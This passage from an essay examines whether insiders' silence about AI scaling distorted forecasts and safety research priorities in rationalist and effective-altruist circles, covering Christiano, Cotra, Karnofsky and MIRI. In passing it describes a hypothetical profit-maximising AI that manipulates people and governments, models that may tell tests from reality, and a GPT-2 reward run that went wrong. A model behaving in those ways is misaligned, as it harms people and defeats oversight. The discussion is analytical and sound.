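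The benefits come from people not being taken by surprise. A company that underestimates its own model won't guard it properly against theft, and may wrongly assume the model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments also respond to what AI systems have been shown to do. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

He had several reasons for thinking that publishing did little harm. The people pushing AI forward already worked with the models every day, so they learned less from a published test than outsiders did. Many of them were also moving as fast as money and hardware allowed. And rivals often found ideas on their own. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it does better when it writes out its reasoning step by step, and OpenAI's staff had discussed this before they trained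 the model.

Christiano's more surprising argument was that the later benefits of some acceleration make up for the time lost now. He was thinking of work on agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. Improving them uses up easy gains that someone would otherwise have made later. He guessed that if this brings AI forward by one day now, it slows later progress by about half a day. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the real problem and governments are taking notice. On those figures, the half day regained later makes up for the day lost now. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable for the amount regained, so the result could be anything from a full day's loss to a gain worth 0.8 of a day.

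Christiano didn't present this as a complete argument. He was speaking only for himself, knew that many effective altruists disagreed, and complained that hardly anyone had written out the case against sharing. ARC Evals was more cautious, and left out the transcripts and the details of its agents when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that August.

Christiano's argument applies only partly to scaling before GPT-3. One more enthusiast added little in 2023, when dozens of companies were already building large language models. In 2018 almost nobody but OpenAI was building them, so convincing a second laboratory could have mattered a great deal. Christiano was also defending the publication of test results, whereas a believer in scaling would have been telling people how to build the models.

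The part about using up easy gains applies much better. Christiano thought the world would be safer if people had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on worse computers, because each further step would have been ruinously expensive and easier to regulate. By that reasoning, persuading laboratories to scale up in 2015 could have done some good, and successful silence would have let cheap hardware accumulate and made a later race faster. He didn't extend this argument to 2023, when he thought further acceleration was harmful on balance. Someone who kept quiet in 2017 to delay progress therefore needed to know whether a year of delay was worth more early on than later, and nobody in the 2019 debate had tried to work that out.

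## Did silence distort forecasts and research priorities?

Most people on the rationalist forums didn't take scaling seriously until 2020 or later. Insiders may have kept quiet, readers may have heard the argument and disbelieved it, or the evidence may have been public but hardly read. The surviving records fit disbelief best. Silence probably changed most forecasts only slightly, though it may have had more influence on what safety researchers chose to study.

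### Silence, disbelief or neglect?

If silence was the main cause of distorted forecasts, people with friends at AI laboratories should have expected AI sooner than people who only read the forums, and forum opinion should have moved once the insiders published. People with such friends do seem to have expected AI sooner. But OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, and opinion in the old threads changed little until outsiders began using GPT-3 that summer.

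If disbelief explains the silence, the threads should contain technical objections from people who knew the argument for scaling, and demonstrations should have persuaded readers more than testimony did. Cannell's critics in 2015 fit this explanation well, as does the prediction in a 2019 post that laboratories with brain-sized compute budgets would end up waiting for better algorithms.

A later episode is a cleaner test, because by then nobody could keep scaling secret. In December 2025, Yudkowsky invited people to correct his view that overly long timelines had controlled the funding of AI safety (*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, 2025). One reply to the LessWrong version recalled that in 2022 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300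 million in 2050. A public report from 2020 had predicted a billion-dollar run by 2025, which was much closer to what happened. The superforecasters could also talk to experts who expected faster progress, but they were not persuaded.

If forum members neglected scaling, important documents about it should have drawn few comments and links. Baidu's error curves drew few, as did Cannell's 2015 post after its first summer, but readers discussed OpenAI's compute chart, GPT-2 and "The Bitter Lesson" at length.

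The three explanations also overlap. Someone who had already dismissed scaling had no reason to read a long Baidu paper about error curves, so some of the neglect came from disbelief. Silence may in turn have caused some of the disbelief, since readers who can't judge a technical argument look at who else takes it seriously.

### What insiders told their friends

By 2016, AI researchers were advising Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation close to the effective altruism movement and the largest funder of AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that "transformative AI" had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He meant AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The technical advisers he had talked to most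 were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends. With three other researchers, they were drawing up a list of the kinds of reasoning that AI still couldn't reproduce, and their combined views also implied a chance of at least 10%.

Karnofsky explained that the forecast depended on whether AI would need a very large number of specialised insights or only a few general methods. He noticed that people who expected a few methods to be enough tended to think that the brain reuses a few algorithms, as Cannell had argued the year before. Karnofsky thought deep learning might produce transformative AI with perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar importance. This is closer to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis than the strong one, so if his advisers already believed the strong form, their view did not appear in his post.

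He also warned that his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations", and that he couldn't expect to convince anyone in a single post. The post gave forum readers his number and an outline of the reasoning, but not the details that might have persuaded them. His advisers hadn't decided whether to publish their list, though he hoped they would, and nothing in the post suggests that anyone considered the details dangerous.

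The following year, insiders argued for scaling itself. In a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalled the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". He said a couple of leading safety researchers who worked on machine learning had begun arguing that AI was five years away and promoting "the scaling-first worldview". MacAskill now thinks they were remarkably insightful about the direction but expected AI much too soon, and that his own timelines were wrong then. Jessica Taylor's "short timelines bug" dates from the same year and may refer to the same episode.

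Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, had better evidence than memory because he had collected forecasts in 2017. He asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely general AI was to have arrived by each year, without seeing each other's answers. He looked up the curves in 2025 and found eight medians of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with 2034 in the middle. In *My AI Opinions*, a recent forecast on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also gives a median of 2034, for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

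By 2018 some of these people were asking for secrecy. A commenter on the LessWrong thread remembered a confidential talk hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was risky. The commenter gave no names and didn't mention scaling, but this is a fairly direct account of influential people keeping quiet for fear of speeding up AI.

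Others had different reasons for saying little. A researcher at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy was frustrated when someone at Open Philanthropy wouldn't share their opinion on a question because the funder didn't want its grantees to copy its beliefs. Yudkowsky says he has long told people to "shut up about trading their stupid little timelines", which he compares to astrological signs. One LessWrong user recalled giving about a 20% chance in 2016 that scaled-up deep learning would be enough, when academic colleagues strongly discouraged even that much belief.

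The case for scaling circulated mostly by word of mouth. Funders and philosophers in Oxford heard it long before the average forum reader did.

### The public forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted the best-known public forecast on LessWrong in September 2020. People call it the "biological anchors" report. She revised her numbers two years later, as Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, explained. Together with the few estimates from MIRI's staff, the record looks like this:

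| Date | Forecaster | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI: at least 10% by 2036 |
| 2017 | Eight Future of Humanity Institute staff (unpublished until 2025) | General AI: middle median 2034 |
| 2017 | MIRI, rough collective estimate | General AI: medium-to-high probability that it has not arrived by 2035 |
| September 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI: about 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
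| 2021 | Nate Soares of MIRI | General AI: about 85% by 2070 |
| August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI: 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040, 60% by 2050 |

The most striking gap is between the private Oxford figure from 2017, which was 2034, and the public figure from 2020, which was 2050. MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Someone who relied on published forecasts would therefore have expected AI much later than many of the people who discussed it in private.

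Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky that Cotra was predicting software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. General AI could exist for some time before that happened. Barnett thinks a median of around 2050 is still reasonable for such a change, though his own median is 2045.

Cotra's method also shows that someone can believe in scaling and still expect a long wait. She began with estimates of how much computing a brain does and assumed that a transformative model would need to be roughly comparable in size. She then used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples such a model would need. The computation each example required depended on how long it takes to tell whether the model is doing well, which is about a second or less for next-word prediction but could be hours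 or days for learning a new skill. Finally, she projected when someone could afford the total, given cheaper computers, better algorithms and bigger budgets.

She gave an 80% chance that the techniques of 2020 would produce transformative AI if someone scaled them up by a large but not astronomical amount. That is close to the scaling hypothesis, yet her median forecast for transformative AI was still 2050. If an insider had told her in 2019 that scaling would work, she would already have mostly believed it.

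Cotra's biggest mistake seems to have been about algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was close on spending and the price of compute, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she had assumed. Over five years, training becomes about 4 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. She had warned that she had done very little research on this part of the model.

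Insiders could have helped her here, because laboratories tend to keep better algorithms secret. But she also set aside some of the public evidence. Her main source, a 2020 study from OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match an old image network had halved every 16 months, a 13-fold gain over five years. She assumed that the compute needed for a transformative model would halve only every two to three and a half years.

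In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier and explained why at length. Her most important reason was that AI might transform the world by automating most of AI research, even if it couldn't do nearly everything a remote worker can. She had also decided that early systems might not need to learn new skills efficiently, and she gave more weight to scaling up language models to about the size of a brain. Progress on some public tests had beaten forecasters' expectations, and she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. None of these reasons relied on someone disclosing information that had been kept secret.

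She also wrote that for two years people had told her that her timelines were too long, and almost never that they were too short. Most of her friends expected AI soon. She suspected that she was changing her mind too slowly because a big revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable.

Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI got most of the attention. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on the EA Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a reader immediately suggested adding her 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

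Soares likewise explained his 2021 figure with public evidence. He recalled that fifteen years earlier, people had said general AI was far off because computers couldn't do things like recognise images or play Go, and said that computers could now do nearly all of those things. He had also tried adjusting his expectations until good and bad surprises came equally often, and ended up expecting rapid progress.

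Other forecasters needed measurements more than opinions, and an insider's sincere belief in scaling would not have been a substitute. The GPT-3 paper included test scores for eight models of different sizes. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a LessWrong post, plotted those scores against each model's prediction loss and used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate how larger models would do. Scores on most kinds of test improved at surprisingly similar rates, although arithmetic and unscrambling words showed no progress at first and then rose sharply. The post suggested that another hundredfold increase in compute probably wouldn't be enough to beat many of the tests. Nobody could have drawn those graphs in 2018, because the larger models didn't exist yet.

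### An illustration

Some invented numbers show how far an insider's word could have moved a forecast. Imagine a forum reader in 2018 who gives the scaling hypothesis a 10% chance. The reader thinks human-level AI has a 60% chance of arriving within 20 years if the hypothesis is true, and a 15% chance if it is false. The overall forecast is:

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 19.5%

An insider then tells the reader that scaling will work. Insiders can be wrong or have something to sell, so the reader decides that the statement is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. This multiplies the odds by three, from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, and the reader now gives scaling a 25% chance. The new forecast is:

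0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 26.25%

The reader's belief in scaling has more than doubled, but their forecast has risen by only about seven percentage points. The reader would have to be about 78% sure of scaling to reach a forecast of 50%, and that would take evidence about 32 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Conversations rarely provide evidence that strong, but using GPT-3 for an afternoon might have.

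Silence can also mislead a reader who expects insiders to talk. Suppose the factor of three comes from assuming that the insider would speak up 60% of the time if scaling was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The insider would then stay silent 40% of the time if scaling was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong, so silence halves the odds that scaling is right. The reader's belief in scaling falls to about 5% and the forecast to about 17%. A reader who knew that the insider had promised to keep quiet would ignore the silence and keep the forecast at 19.5%.

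These changes are small partly because the evidence is about scaling and only indirectly about dates. Cotra calculated that two years of observation and further thought had also shifted her odds by a factor of about three, but that factor applied directly to whether transformative AI would arrive by 2036, so it raised her probability from 15% to 35%.

The same conversation matters much more for research priorities. Before it, scaling accounts for 0.06 of the 0.195 chance of early AI, or 31%. Afterwards, it accounts for 0.15 of 0.2625, or 57%. A safety researcher who wants to prepare for early AI would go from treating scaling as one possibility among several to treating it as the main one. Silence could therefore have done real damage to research even if it barely changed the forecasts.

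### Prosaic AI alignment

Paul Christiano, however, had already published a reason to prepare for scaling, so safety researchers didn't have to wait for an insider. In "Prosaic AI alignment" (2016), he considered the possibility that people would build general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. In that scenario, a large neural network might reproduce the quick, intuitive part of human thinking. Researchers could add fairly simple kinds of memory and attention, then train the whole system with some version of reinforcement learning.

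Christiano thought nobody knew how to make such a system safe. His example was an automated company trained to maximise profit. If the training worked extremely well, the company might outcompete human businesses by making cheaper goods, but also by manipulating people and influencing governments. Its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its hardware and reward. Building the system wouldn't necessarily teach anyone how to fix this, so he saw no good reason to wait for it before working on the problem.

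The argument holds even if scaling is unlikely to produce general AI. If known techniques are enough, general AI could come relatively soon and leave little time to prepare. Researchers can also start work at once, because they can experiment on techniques that already exist but not on ones yet to be invented. The imaginary reader who gives scaling a 10% chance could accept all of this without hearing from any insider.

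That makes it harder to blame silence for the lack of such research. The AI Alignment Forum republished the essay in November 2018, so forum readers could read a good argument for it well over a year before GPT-3. Many safety researchers had other objections. Some thought Christiano's proposed methods wouldn't work, and others thought nobody could make a system safe without understanding it from the ground up. Learning that a colleague at OpenAI believed in scaling wouldn't have answered either objection.

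### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, on mathematical questions about how an ideal agent should reason. In 2016 it added a second, with Jessica Taylor as lead author, about systems that resembled the machine learning of the day but were far more capable. One of the second agenda's eight problems was how to get a system to detect when its training examples left it unclear what people wanted. Another was how a less capable overseer could check the work of a more capable machine, which later became a central problem for language models.

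Taylor left in 2017, and MIRI soon put the agenda aside. MIRI called 2017 "a big transitional year", as it took on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. It hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares described the general aim as "deconfusion", or getting to where researchers could think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. By then MIRI was keeping its research private by default, and some of that research was an attempt to replace the usual way of training neural networks.

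In hindsight, MIRI moved away from the most relevant technology just before it took off. But its leaders did not lack inside information. By Taylor's account, in 2017 they came to expect AI sooner, and Soares openly considered the possibility that deep learning was close to producing it. They thought deep learning systems would be too opaque to make safe, so a stronger belief in scaling would have made them more eager to find an alternative.

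At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the alternative research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Five years later, a MIRI employee said an ambitious push in 2020 and 2021 had been absolutely the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The employee didn't say what the idea was, or whether this was the last stage of the earlier programme or a new project.

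MIRI's secrecy had a documented drawback. Other people can learn from failed research if they can see what was tried and why it went wrong, and MIRI's closed work showed them very little of either. Outsiders also couldn't point out a flaw in 2018 that might have saved two years of work, though nobody knows whether they would have found one. An EA Forum user who wanted to judge MIRI's record asked for at least the number of hours it had spent on each secret project. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no complete list because it preferred donors who would let it try strange things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI.

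One researcher agreed an exception to the policy with MIRI and went on publishing work on how to train systems safely using Christiano's methods. Yudkowsky faced a bigger obstacle. In September 2021 he told a group of researchers that he had a few ideas he called stupid to try in machine learning, but that they would need a sizeable closed project full of trustworthy people. He didn't think such a project existed. This is one of the few clear cases of someone wanting to do neural network research but not doing it because it had to stay secret, although it comes from more than a year after GPT-3.

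### Who studied the safety of language models?

Before GPT-3, the most important safety experiments on language models took place inside OpenAI. They built on a method that Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better clip in each pair. One network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training another network, which controlled the robot or played the game.

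In September 2019 OpenAI's researchers published a version of this for GPT-2. People compared several continuations of a passage and picked the best, and about 5,000 of these judgments were enough to change the model's style noticeably. The model was less successful at summarizing articles, because it learned to copy whole sentences from them. In one run, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep, and by the time they woke the model had learned to write the most obscene text it could. Laboratories later used descendants of this method to turn language models into chatbots.

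Some of these people, including Amodei, did take scaling seriously. Two of his co-authors, Alec Radford and Tom Brown, worked on the GPT models. Christiano, by contrast, had publicly argued for preparing. So it is plausible that private belief in scaling led a small group to study language models early, while safety researchers elsewhere saw less reason to.

Limited access explains at least some of this pattern, though. OpenAI had the models, the computers and the staff to run them, and it didn't release the largest version of GPT-2 until November 2019. Outsiders could have experimented with the smaller versions from February, but those wrote rambling prose, and someone who didn't expect them to improve much would reasonably have worked on something else.

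A few people outside the laboratories did related work without powerful models. The nonprofit Ought tested some of Christiano's ideas by having people play the part of the AI. Redwood Research set out to run the practical alignment experiments that safety researchers with very different views all wanted. It was only a couple of months old in September 2021, well over a year after GPT-3 became public.

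### Would openness have changed much?

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of this research, was already acting on the possibility of early AI. Karnofsky wrote in a 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that he would have given the subject lower priority if he had thought transformative AI had a negligible chance of arriving within 20 years. A commenter on the LessWrong thread believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years, partly because its staff thought they could do more good if AI came soon. If so, a shorter official forecast would have changed its grants less than one might expect.

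Yudkowsky didn't accept this as a defence. He thought that a funder who treats early AI as unlikely gets papers that treat it the same way, and that such papers usually do more harm than good. He also suspected that researchers knew what their funder wanted to hear. The commenters who had dealt with Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about its staff, but none could show what its grantees would have written if it had told them to expect AI in 2030.

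The best reason to doubt that openness would have helped is that the insiders were themselves focused on agents. In 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two others published a list of practical safety problems, which they justified partly by the trend towards reinforcement learning and agents acting in the world. Christiano's essay made a similar assumption. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders were still betting on game-playing programs. If all of them had told the forums everything they believed, safety researchers would probably have studied game-playing agents, and GPT-2 would have surprised them anyway.

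By the second half of 2019, OpenAI's staff had scaling measurements, which were much more useful to share. Publishing them immediately would have given outside researchers about six months' extra notice. Some might have used it well, but Redwood took about a year to get started even after GPT-3 came out.
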